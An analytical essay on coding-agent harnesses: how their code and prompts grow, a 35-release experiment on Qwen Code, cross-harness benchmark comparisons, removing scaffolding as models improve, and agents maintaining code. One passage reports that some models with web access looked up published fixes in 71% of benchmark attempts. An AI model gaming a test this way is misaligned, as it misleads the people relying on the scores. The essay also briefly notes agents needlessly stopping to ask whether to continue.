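Studies of real coding work have mostly not found this decline. Gloaguen and colleagues found that a file's length had no significant effect on success. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions in which length, order and conflicting instructions did not significantly affect how well agents followed their instructions. Wang and colleagues padded skills with unrelated text and detected no loss. The benefit of a new rule shrank markedly only when the skill filled about three-quarters of the text the model could take in.

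The most likely explanation is that the laboratory tests apply every rule to every answer. In a coding session, most of the file is irrelevant to the task, and the model has to follow only the few instructions that apply. If so, the length of a file matters less than how many of its rules apply to every task, as general prohibitions do. The number of such rules is growing too. In the files that Shanto and colleagues tracked, developers added 685 headings for lists of dos and don'ts and removed 145.

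## Does harness code grow, and does the growth buy anything?

The code that loads instruction files, runs tools and trims conversations is ordinary software, so Lehman would have expected it to grow. Published counts of its size over time are rare. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes substantial growth in Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, but doesn't give its length at each release. It reports that one pull request in release 0.3.0 added 14,550 lines, while a clean-up in release 0.5.0 removed 817.

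In *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, Dai (2026) examined the commit history of Pi, a harness that its developers advertise as minimal. The package that runs the agent has 2,368 lines, but the whole repository has 146,170. The developers have also added things they once rejected. For example, they dismissed coaching individual models but now maintain a 2,998-line program that generates a catalogue of models' quirks. Dai calls this accretion, but much of the new code does useful work, such as recovering a session after a crash, so it is evidence of growth rather than of leftover code. By contrast, LangChain cut the default instructions in its Deep Agents harness.

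A harness can also work with very little code. Barbaste and colleagues note that reported bug-fixing scores for mini-SWE-agent, a research harness with a core of about 100 lines, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. But the scores come from different models and dates. To find out what the extra code contributes, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change only the harness.

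### Frequent releases and growing backlogs

Before running such an experiment, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed five open-source harnesses from March 2025 to February 2026 and compared them with two established programs, Microsoft's code editor VS Code and the command-line tool GitHub CLI.

| Project | Releases per week | Commits per day | Median review time | Issues closed | Issues still open |
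| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 34.2 | 3 hours | 54% | 3,965 |
| Codex | 12.4 | 13.0 | 3 hours | 78% | 1,238 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 21.0 | 4 hours | 82% | 1,808 |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 19.9 | 18 hours | 57% | 444 |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4 hours | 69% | 62 |
| VS Code | 0.8 | 47.9 | Under 1 hour | 89% | 4,278 |
| GitHub CLI | 0.6 | 4.8 | 39 hours | 82% | 200 |

The release figures are less extreme than they look, because they include previews and nightly builds. Fewer than 50 of Qwen Code's 288 releases were stable versions. Paixão and colleagues counted only stable versions and found 175 releases of Codex in about sixteen months, or roughly 2.5 a week, which is about three times the rate of VS Code. OpenCode is unusual even counting only stable releases, with 930 in about fourteen months.

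VS Code's developers also made more commits per day than those of any harness and reviewed changes faster. The harnesses differ more clearly in the size of their releases, which averaged 7 to 14 commits, compared with 421 for VS Code and 52 for GitHub CLI. Harness users therefore get changes soon after developers make them, often through automatic updates.

The issue backlogs are more worrying. OpenCode went from no open issues to nearly 4,000 in under a year. VS Code had slightly more open issues, but it had received 40,074 in the period, almost five times as many as OpenCode. Gemini CLI's backlog levelled off at around 1,800, so a growing backlog isn't inevitable. An issue can be a feature request or a duplicate as well as a bug, and maintainers can close thousands at once, as VS Code's did in December 2025. The size of a backlog is therefore a better measure of how well maintainers keep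 up with demand than of the condition of the code.

### Thirty-five releases with the same model

Ben Sghaier and colleagues installed 35 successive stable releases of Qwen Code, from 0.0.10 to 0.10.3, and connected each one to the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct. They ran the model on their own server so that nobody could change it during the study.

Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. An engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 20 of the tasks, up to an hour for 25 and up to four hours for the other five. A task counted as resolved only if the agent's fix passed all the tests. The agent had ten minutes per task and tried each one twice, for a total of 3,500 runs across all releases.

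The share of tasks resolved averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend. Suppliers usually price model use by the token, a unit of text. Token use rose 71%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. Along the way, it fell to about 217,000 at release 0.1.4 before climbing again.

The researchers tested both trends with a rank correlation, which here compares the order of the releases by date with their order by resolve rate or token count. The correlation is 1 if every release has a higher value than all earlier ones, −1 if every release has a lower value, and near 0 if the values don't tend to rise or fall over time. For the resolve rate, it was 0.21. If there were no real trend, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 23% of the time. For tokens, the correlation was 0.74, and the corresponding probability was less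 than 1 in 10,000.

The 35 releases had average scores between 23% and 39%. Some of this variation is noise, since two runs of the same release disagreed on about 12% of the tasks. Run-to-run variation alone would spread the averages over roughly 10 points, rather than the 16 observed, so some releases were probably better than others. But a 7-point change between neighbouring releases would still occur by chance once or twice in the series.

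The harness may still have improved. The correlation was slightly positive, and the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points over the whole period. Ben Sghaier and colleagues write that the resolve rate peaked early at about 39% and never recovered, but they also report 39.4% for release 0.4.1, near the middle of the series. The safer conclusion is that token use rose a lot and any gain in bug fixing was too small to detect.

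### Where the extra tokens came from

Ben Sghaier and colleagues compared the first five releases with the last five. In the later releases, the prompt at the start of a task was about 8% longer, because the system prompt and tool definitions had grown, and the agent took 18% more turns. These increases compound because every turn resends the whole conversation.

These changes probably explain only about half of the increase. If each turn added the same amount of text as before, tokens from the repeated opening prompt would have risen by 27% (1.08 × 1.18) and tokens from the accumulated history by 39% (1.18²), so the total should have risen by 27% to 39%, well short of 71%. The tools may also have returned longer results, or a few very long runs may have raised the average. Failed attempts used 2.7 times as many tokens as successful ones, so an agent that spends longer on tasks it can't solve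 raises the average considerably.

In release 0.1.5, for example, changes to tools probably raised token use. The release came out one day after 0.1.4 and resolved the same 26% of tasks, but tokens per task rose by 52% and tool calls rose from 7.3 to 10.6. Two of its six pull requests affected how the agent worked. One rewrote the search tools, and the other changed how the harness presents tool results to the model. The researchers did not test the pull requests separately, so each one's contribution is unknown.

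Between releases 0.2.3 and 0.3.0, token use more than doubled, from 259,000 to 599,600 per task. This time the resolve rate also rose, from 26% to 33%. The gain could be noise, but this update doesn't support the claim that users paid more without getting better results.

The cost may have risen less than the token count. Liu and Han (2026) found in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that nearly all the input tokens in their tests were cached text from earlier turns. One supplier charged about 3% of the normal input price for cached text, and another charged 29%.

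Qwen Code's opening prompt has grown much more since the experiment ended. Paixão and colleagues found that by August 2026 its first request was 4.5 times as long as in the earliest release they captured. Tool definitions had grown from 9,317 to 90,317 characters, and release 0.21.2 alone added 65,282. The experiment stopped at release 0.10.3, so it didn't test whether this later growth helped.

### Which changes carried risk

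The Qwen Code project had more than 300 automated tests, including tests of the whole program. All the changes behind the documented regressions passed every existing check, because the checks only covered whether the software worked, not its resolve rate, tokens or tool calls. Ben Sghaier and colleagues think these weren't measured probably because of the cost of running a benchmark for every change. Without such measurements, users who notice that an agent has got worse tend to blame the model.

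The researchers also looked for warning signs in 22 properties of each release, such as the number of contributors and the share of changed lines that went into new features. They ran the comparison once across all releases and once on the changes from each release to the next. A positive number in the table means the two quantities compared tended to rise together.

| Property of the release | Comparison | Resolve rate | Tokens per task |
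| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger share of new features | All releases | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Larger share of refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | All releases | −0.37 | No clear link |
| Larger share of bug fixes | One release to the next | No clear link | +0.34 |
| Larger pull requests on average | One release to the next | No clear link | −0.44 |
| More lines deleted | One release to the next | No clear link | −0.35 |

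The paper's conclusion that new features are the only catalyst for better resolve rates is doubtful. When successive releases were compared, the correlation between features and the resolve rate fell to 0.16 and was no longer significant. Across all releases, the number of bug reports correlated slightly more strongly with the resolve rate than features did. Bug reports don't make an agent better at fixing code, so both correlations may simply reflect the project attracting more work and more users over time.

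The link between deletions and lower token use makes sense, since removing unused tools can shorten the prompt. But the researchers tested 22 properties against three outcomes, and about three of those 66 tests would look significant by chance. The comparison of successive releases produced only five significant results. The paper says the p-values for these correlations were corrected, but they match uncorrected ones.

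Ben Sghaier and colleagues identify two parts of the harness as risky to change: the layer that formats requests to the model and reads its replies, and context management, which chooses and compresses what the model receives. They consider changes to security and to extension features such as plugins safer. This is plausible, because the first two parts directly affect what the model reads. In release 0.5.0, for instance, a change to the code that translates the model's tool requests coincided with a drop in the resolve rate. The paper gives the new rate as 32.5% in one place and 27% in another, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

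The statistics behind this ranking are too weak to rely on. Each analysis allowed up to 270 comparisons between ten components, nine properties and three outcomes. About 13 of them would look significant by chance, but the researchers found only five in one analysis and six in the other. Changing a risky component can also help. Release 0.1.2 repaired the code that compresses long conversations, and token use fell by 26% with almost no change in the resolve rate.

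### What a bug-fixing benchmark leaves out

The experiment covers one harness, one model and one benchmark. Keeping the model fixed was necessary to isolate the effect of the harness, but it may have put later releases at a disadvantage if developers had adapted them to newer models. The test model uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, and a stronger model might handle a long prompt or extra tools better.

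SWE-bench Verified doesn't measure most of what users might want from a new release. Release 0.3.0 added translations of the interface and an output format that makes the agent easier for other programs to use. Neither is likely to help fix a bug in a Python library, but both could matter to the people who asked for them. The benchmark also doesn't measure security, ease of use or recovery from crashes. Most code in the production harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined served purposes like these, so a flat resolve rate doesn't mean the added code was useless.

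Liu and Han ran a small check on a different harness with a much stronger model. They tested Claude Opus 5 on 45 difficult SWE-bench tasks, using a September 2025 release of Claude Code and a release about a year newer. The model solved 34 tasks with the old release and 35 or 36 with the new one, while the average cost per task rose from $0.73 to between $1.51 and $1.83. Much of the extra cost probably came from extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because only the newer release turned it on by default. With 45 tasks and a single run of the old release, the comparison could have missed a real improvement of several points.

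### Swapping the whole harness

Comparing different harnesses can reveal larger effects than comparing releases of one harness, because different harnesses vary more in design. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated runs without changing anything to see how much results varied by chance.

On the 45 difficult tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Running the same harness again also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code, a large product, and mini-SWE-agent, a tiny research harness, fixed bugs about equally well, with an average difference across four models of 0.2 percentage points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2).

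Some combinations of model and harness did differ. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set, probably because it lacked code to tell the model to continue when a reply hit the maximum length, which Claude Code did. OpenCode stopped at a cut-off reply in 34 runs, and 33 of them failed. Raising the length limit seemed to help, though the improvement was not statistically significant. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the difficult tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

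Cost also depended on the combination of model and harness. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the difficult tasks, the three harnesses' costs were within 10% of one another. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code's instructions and tool definitions take up 16,600 tokens at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent still took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens.

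Other studies report much larger effects on success:

- *Harness-Bench* (2026) found a 23.8-point spread between six harnesses running the same set of models, as Liu and Han report.
- *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that success and cost varied substantially between harnesses with the model fixed. Liu and Han put the spread at 27.4 points for five harnesses on one model.
- *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compared entries on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. GPT-5 scored 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex.

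These spreads are too large to dismiss as noise, since ten repeated runs of one setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by at most 6 points. But they don't all measure the value of a better-developed harness. In the *Claw-SWE-Bench* comparison, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The Terminal-Bench figures come from separate submissions rather than a controlled experiment.

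Internet access can distort scores too. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and cut off access. If a comparison allows web access, a harness with better web tools could score higher because it helps the model find the published fix.

The type of task and the strength of the model may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Harness-Bench* tests workflows that require an agent to coordinate tools, track its progress and recover from errors, so harness code should matter more there than in a short bug fix. The *Harness-Bench* results also show that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness, according to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026). Liu and Han cite an experiment in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could read only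 20,000 tokens at once.

A harness can therefore make a big difference when it supplies something the model needs, such as a working connection, enough context or a prompt to continue. Beyond that, the controlled tests suggest that more harness code changes the cost of fixing bugs more than the success rate. But training can make a model depend more on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models' scores varied much less.

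## Will better models let developers remove the scaffolding?

If much of a harness raises the cost of a task without improving the result, developers have a good reason to delete that part, and a better model may let them. In a 2026 account of a harness that builds whole applications, Anthropic engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran wrote that each component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". For example, a developer might add a separate planning step because the model plans badly. When a new model plans well on its own, the step is no longer useful.

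leehanchung takes the argument furthest, predicting that almost all harness code will "dissolve into the next generation of models" and advising teams to treat theirs as something that lasts 90 days. In 2023, teams built elaborate systems for finding passages in documents because models could read only short texts. In 2024 they built fixed workflows because models couldn't call tools reliably. Both weaknesses have since shrunk. The essay recommends asking how long each part would take to remove once it became obsolete. A part that would take an hour is harmless, but one that would take a week is a debt.

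### The bitter lesson

The argument draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton claimed that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. His explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to work as if the supply were fixed. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but the gains later level off, and the built-in knowledge can get in the way of methods that would make better use of the extra computing power.

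Chess is Sutton's best-known example. Many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go through search and learning from self-play. Sutton describes similar histories in speech recognition and computer vision. An agent's harness also contains a lot of human knowledge, such as how to divide up a job and when to check the work, so better models might replace it too.

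The history is more mixed than the essay suggests. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) points out that Stockfish, the top chess program since 2020, combines a cleverly engineered search with a small learned network that judges positions. Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading of Sutton, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically done worse than those relying on computation. She also asks whose knowledge is involved in language models, which learn from human writing.

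The soft reading of Sutton's essay is enough to support the argument for removing scaffolding, but it describes which methods win over decades. Sutton accepted that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, which is when a team with a product to ship this year needs results. His essay therefore gives developers reason to expect that their scaffolding will become obsolete, but it doesn't assure them that they will notice when this happens.

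Martin (2025) describes failing to notice that his scaffolding had begun to hold his system back. He follows a rule from the researcher Hyung Won Chung that developers should add the structure that current computing power and data require, then remove it later because it will hold back further progress. In late 2024 Martin released a research agent that split each request into report sections and had several workers research and write them in parallel. It avoided tool calls because they were unreliable. Tool calls became reliable within months, but the fixed structure kept him from using them. He rebuilt the system around agents that could call tools, but each agent still wrote its own section. The reports were still disjointed until he moved all the writing into one final step.

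Martin gives a good benchmark score for the final version but none for the earlier ones, so the size of the improvement is unknown. *Delete All the Code*, the software company Alation's account of rebuilding its database agent, reports that better models brought no gain until developers removed the old multi-agent design. If that is typical, obsolete structure not only adds complexity but can also cancel out the benefit of a new model.

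### What Anthropic took out

The context resets that Anthropic called "dead weight" each started a fresh agent with a written handover, which added delay, tokens and coordination code. Anthropic had used them because summarising the history, as Codex does, did not stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up too early. Rajasekaran said Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the problem, and he dropped the resets.

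Rajasekaran's next harness had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. An evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and failed any sprint that fell below a set standard. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on the criteria for finishing it, and one sprint had 27. Building a tool for making video games cost over 20 times as much with this harness as with a single agent. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the harness produced one that Rajasekaran could play.

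He then tried to simplify the harness, first by cutting it back radically and adding some new ideas at the same time. The result didn't match the original, and he could no longer tell which parts had mattered. After that he removed one component at a time and looked at the effect.

With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without them. He kept the planner because the generator built less ambitious applications without it. He also kept the evaluator, but had it check the work at the end instead of after every sprint. On a music-production program, it still found serious gaps, including a record button that captured no sound. Even with the simplified harness, that run took about four hours and $124. This is good evidence that the sprints could be removed but weak evidence of what removing them gained, because Rajasekaran judged the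 results himself and reports no runs of the same task with and without sprints.

The largest cut was to Claude Code's system prompt. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), developers removed over 80% of it for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations. They had made a much smaller cut for an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, whose accompanying release shortened the prompt from 188 lines to 169, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025).

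The headline figure overstates how much simpler the whole product became:

- The product team's Cat Wu told the programmer Simon Willison that each model now has its own system prompt and that older models keep the full version, as Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, records. The developers therefore have more prompts to look after.
- Instructions on code review and verification moved into skills, and the harness now holds back some tool definitions until the model searches for them.
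- The system prompt is only part of the built-in text. Piebald, a company that catalogues Claude Code's prompts, also lists about 40 reminders that the harness can insert during a session.

Memory may need less pruning for a different reason, which is that better models may write fewer useless notes. In the Pokémon comparison, Opus 4.6's notes filled fewer files than those of the older Sonnet 3.5, although nobody had tidied them. Sonnet 3.5 had copied down what characters said, while Opus 4.6 recorded tactics and lessons from its own failures.

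OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly warns developers against carrying over every old instruction, because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. For GPT-5.6, the company reported that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding runs while cutting tokens by 41–66%, figures that Willison quotes. Both companies benefit if customers believe a new model will let them throw out old code, but their own products would suffer if that belief were false.

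### Vercel's five questions

Developers most often cite a case from Vercel, a web-hosting company. Its internal agent, d0, answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. Qu writes in *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* that the original version was fragile and slow and needed constant maintenance. Vercel replaced the agent's 18 specialised tools with two, one for running shell commands and one for running queries. Claude Opus 4.5 could then use ordinary search commands to look through the files describing the company's data.

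ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) reports that the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. The simplified agent was also 3.5 times as fast and used 37% fewer tokens.

The test had five questions, so the improvement was from four right answers to five. If the two agents were equally good and exactly one of the ten runs failed, it would be the old agent's run half the time. An agent that answers 55% of questions correctly would get all five right about once in 20 tries. d0 handles over 1,200 requests a day, according to AI Council's *We Solved Agent Building*, so a larger test should have been easy to assemble. Vercel's *How to build agents with filesystems and bash* also says that the same approach cut the cost of summarising a sales call from about $1.00 to $0.25 and improved the summaries.

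d0 started with an advantage, because Vercel had already documented its data well. Much of the human knowledge that a specialised tool might contain was in those files, and it stayed there.

*Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) reports a different result from a larger test, run with Vercel, in which agents answered questions about a collection of GitHub issues and pull requests. In the first run, an agent that queried a database got every answer right for $0.51, while one that used only shell commands got 52.7% right for $3.34. Part of the gap came from faults in the test. Some commands timed out while checking 68,000 files, and five of the "correct" answers needed fixing. Repairing these faults narrowed the gap considerably. The most reliable agent had both tools and used one to check the other, but it used about twice as many tokens as database queries alone.

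This fits Vercel's experience, since d0 kept its query tool. A good specialised tool can do a job more efficiently than searching, even with a model that writes search commands easily. Removing 18 tools may have been right for d0, but the number of tools is a poor guide to which ones are worth keeping.

### Finding out what can go

Rajasekaran's second attempt was an informal ablation. Cutting several parts at once is quicker when nearly all of them are useless. If only one of 39 instructions matters, a team can find it in about six rounds by repeatedly removing half of the remaining candidates. If ten of the 39 matter, removing almost any half will do damage, and the result won't show which deletion caused it. That may have happened in his radical cut, though the new ideas he tried in the same attempt could also have caused the trouble.

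Ablation can reveal only the effects that its tests measure. In April 2026, Anthropic's developers tried to make Opus 4.7 less wordy by adding a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. The change passed several weeks of internal testing. After users complained that the product had got worse, the developers removed prompt lines one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The developers removed the line four days after its release.

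The episode suggests that ablation is useful, since it found a single harmful sentence in a long prompt. It also gives reason for caution about "no measurable loss", the phrase Anthropic used three months later for its 80% cut. By then the company had begun running a broad set of evaluations for every prompt change, so the later claim rests on better testing. But Wu told Willison that her team doesn't have complete confidence in such changes, and it is still adding tests for irritating behaviour, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue.

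Few teams can match that effort. If a small company deletes most of its prompt because Anthropic did, it is relying on evaluations Anthropic ran on its own product.

### Does the scaffolding shrink or move?

Rajasekaran concluded that the range of useful harness designs shifts as models improve, rather than shrinking. A new model makes some old parts unnecessary, but it also makes possible harder tasks that justify new parts. While removing the sprints, for instance, he added instructions for building working AI agents into the applications, a subject the model's training data covered thinly.

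New models also behave in new ways that developers want to correct. The harmful length limit existed only because Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor. OpenAI advises developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to stop and ask the user a question, and more sensitive to instructions in skills and other files. It also supplies new prompts for the model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommended giving coding agents explicit instructions about delegation, tests and acceptance criteria, even though the model generally needs shorter prompts.

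Some parts of the scaffolding stay and become more valuable as models improve. Anthropic let several models summarise their own history under the same setup on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much room it had for summarising, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. A team that had tested Sonnet 4.5 with and without the feature might have deleted it a few months before it became useful.

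Rajasekaran's own evaluator shows the limit of his view. He found that it was unnecessary overhead for work that Opus 4.6 handled well alone, but still helped with work at the edge of the model's ability. If the task stays the same, each new model should leave less for the harness to do, as seems to have happened with d0. The harness takes on different work when its owners use the better model for harder tasks.

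By Lehman's law of continuing growth, the owners of most products in use will probably keep adding features. But if scaffolding "moves" as models improve, the harness could still shrink, grow or stay the same size, and none of these accounts measures how much developers added for each part they removed. The 35-release experiment on Qwen Code kept the model fixed, so it can't show how a better model affects the harness's size.

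### Parts that were never there to help the model

People would still want some harness code even if the model never made a mistake, such as the rule that a user must approve uploads. An employer would want to decide who may see the payroll, and a manager would want a record of what the agent changed. A more capable model would have no more right to decide who sees the payroll, and the manager would still need the record.

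Anthropic's article on harness design urges developers to strip out whatever they can, but it makes an exception for such parts. It suggests dedicated tools for actions that are hard to reverse. An agent with only a shell tool sends the harness a line of text for every action, whether it is listing a folder or deleting a database. With a dedicated tool, the harness receives labelled arguments, so it can ask for confirmation, refuse the action or log it in a form that someone can replay.

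Claude Code's developers have applied this distinction. They removed its separate search tools because the model could search with shell commands, but kept the file-editing tool so that the harness could reliably detect when to show users an approval screen. Wu thinks the developers could remove the editing tool for people who use auto mode, in which a second Claude model checks each action in place of the user. Auto mode would still check actions, though, and it is itself an extra component with thousands of test cases.

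Even leehanchung, who expects most of the harness to disappear, wants a product to keep narrow permissions, approval steps, an audit log and a way to shut the agent down. Similarly, OpenAI advises dropping most uses of "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" from prompts but keeping them for safety rules and actions that should never happen. A prompt can't enforce such rules the way access controls can. For example, d0 has read-only access to the company's data warehouse, so it can't change the data there whatever the model outputs.

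Pruning by benchmark score is dangerous for parts that are meant to prevent problems. An approval step never helps an agent fix a bug and may slow it down, so an ablation that counts only completed tasks will make the step look useless. Teams need to set such parts aside before pruning, or test them separately in the situations they are meant to prevent.

### Behaviour that moves into the model

When developers delete an instruction because a new model no longer needs it, the behaviour it called for usually continues. That behaviour now comes from the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, instead of a sentence anyone can read.

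There is a good case that this makes the system simpler. Claude Code's old rules against unrequested comments, long comments and planning documents were wrong for some users and some code. In transcripts of its staff's sessions, Anthropic also found requests that combined such rules with contradictory ones from skills and users. The new prompt has one sentence instructing the model to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code. That sentence replaced several rules and the exceptions they would have needed, because the model can now judge each case. Developers have less text to maintain and fewer possible conflicts to check.

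Some prompt text only makes up for knowledge the model lacks. An earlier Claude prompt contained a line about the American president, because the model's outdated knowledge could lead it to deny that Trump held the office. Willison reports that the prompt for Opus 4.7 no longer includes the line, which seems to have become unnecessary because that model's training covered events up to January 2026.

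leehanchung goes further and argues that training is the better place to prevent bad behaviour. Any outside rule covers only what its designer foresaw, so a capable agent will eventually meet a case where the rule is wrong. Penalising the behaviour during training changes what the agent tends to do everywhere.

The opposing case is that the complexity remains and has become harder to work with. Developers can read a prompt line, see who added it and delete it. Anthropic withdrew its mistaken length limit in four days. A customer can counteract a habit trained into a rented model only by adding an instruction, which makes the prompt start growing again. A trained behaviour may also disappear without warning in the next model, as the reliable losses between recent OpenAI models suggest.

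Sutton partly supports this side. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wanted researchers to build only the methods that can capture that complexity. On his account, the complexity remains after learning, but in a form that people didn't have to write and can't easily read.

Training can also make a model depend on a particular harness, so a developer who deletes a tool description that looks redundant may be removing something the model was trained to rely on. This dependence isn't absolute. According to leehanchung, Letta Code, a harness from another company, scored 59.1% with Opus 4.5 on its makers' own benchmark, against 41.6% for Claude Code.

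Moving behaviour into the weights reduces the text and code that an agent's developers maintain. Whether they understand the system better depends on the behaviour. They can safely leave comment style to the model's judgement, because many results are acceptable and a bad one is easy to spot. But a rule that certain invoices must be dated the 25th of the month belongs in code, because it has one right answer, which someone may need to look up or change next year.

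## Can agents maintain what agents write?

Agents now maintain some of the code and text around their models. One hopeful argument is that this removes the main cause of software decay. Old programs became expensive because people took so long to understand them, and those who did understand them left. An agent reads quickly and can study the code again whenever it needs to. If an agent could explain the odd exception in the invented billing program in a few minutes instead of six hours, checking and deleting it would be less work than leaving it in place.

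### Reading old code cheaply

Video game reconstruction supports this argument. 404 Media reported in October 2026 that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild games' source code from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. But the task suits agents unusually well. As TechSpot pointed out, software can automatically compare the rebuilt program with the original, so an agent can make many wrong guesses without doing harm. In Lehman's terms, this is close to an S-type problem, which has a fixed specification. A company restructuring its payroll program rarely has such a complete check.

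Google has tried something closer to ordinary maintenance. Programmers often leave "TODO" comments in code that refer to a bug report, and the comments tend to stay after someone fixes the bug. *Agent Distraction* (Saccone and Garikapati, 2026) describes agents that searched Google's code for TODOs whose bugs were marked as fixed or obsolete. The agents then read the history of the bug, the file and later changes, sometimes going back years, and proposed a deletion only if they could confirm that the comment no longer served a purpose. Over six months they removed thousands of comments, and human reviewers accepted more than 95% of the proposals. Deleting a comment is easier than removing code because it can't break the program, but it took the same kind of research that was impractical for the billing program's maintainer.

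Google's agents had bug reports to consult. *The Intent Debt*, an essay on Addy Osmani's website, argues that an agent can explain what code does, but if nobody recorded the reason for it, the agent can only invent one. For example, a 300-millisecond delay could be a deliberate design decision, the result of a test, or a number that someone typed once and never reconsidered. Agents make recorded reasons easier to find because reading takes them little effort, but they can't recover lost ones. This matters for agentic systems because developers rarely explain their changes to prompts.

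### Building on an agent's code

Reading code well is also different from leaving it in good condition for the next change. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this with a method called CodeThread. They started from 1,377 tasks in four programming benchmarks and added an extra step before each one:

1. They deleted the contents of certain functions and asked an agent to write them again.
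2. They kept the rewritten code only if it passed every test that the original code passed and didn't already solve the benchmark task.
3. An agent then attempted the benchmark task twice, once starting from the agent's code and once from the developers' original.

The published results are split by benchmark. Added up over the 406 tasks that all four models have in common, they come to:

| Model | Solved from developers' code | Solved from agent's code |
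| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 | 191 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 |

The average drop is 5.5 percentage points. The largest, 13.1 points, was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from professional code. The figures for the two smallest benchmarks mean little, since a difference of one task there produces a gap of 3 or 6 points.

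Patel and colleagues then looked at the cases in which only one of the two attempts succeeded. Changes in how the inherited code handled bad input helped predict which attempt it would be, while the usual measures of complexity and length did not. For instance, an agent's function might quietly return an empty value where the developers' function would have stopped with an error. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the attempt from the developers' code succeeded were 1.83 times as high, but the statistical model explained little of the variation. A judge model traced about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a change, and most of the rest remain unexplained.

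### Messy code or unfinished work?

Agent-written code could make later changes harder because it is poorly structured or because it contains bugs nobody has noticed. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent makes the first change, then attempts the second twice, once starting from its own code and once from the developers' code. The third change is tested the same way. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. The agents never saw the tests.

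The table shows the share of later tasks that the agent solved while also passing all the tests from earlier tasks.

| Later tasks | Number | From developers' code | From agent's own code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The 1.9% is so low partly because the study's definition of success required agents to repair a fault that nobody had told them about. Counting only the new task is fairer. By that measure, agents did 5.6 points worse overall when they built on their own code, and 7.6 points worse when that code already failed earlier tests. When it passed them, the difference was 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents mainly leave behind failing tests, rather than code that is hard to work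 with.

Tests fail more often because agents never did the earlier job properly than because they broke features that used to work. On average, the agents completed the first task in about 43% of sequences, so more than half of the second tasks began with code that had already failed. In one case, an agent working on python_unidiff, a program for reading lists of code changes, had to add a function that accepts text. Its version dropped the line endings and failed the tests. For the next task, the agent found its own faulty code, copied the approach and failed again. It succeeded at that task when it started from the developers' code instead.

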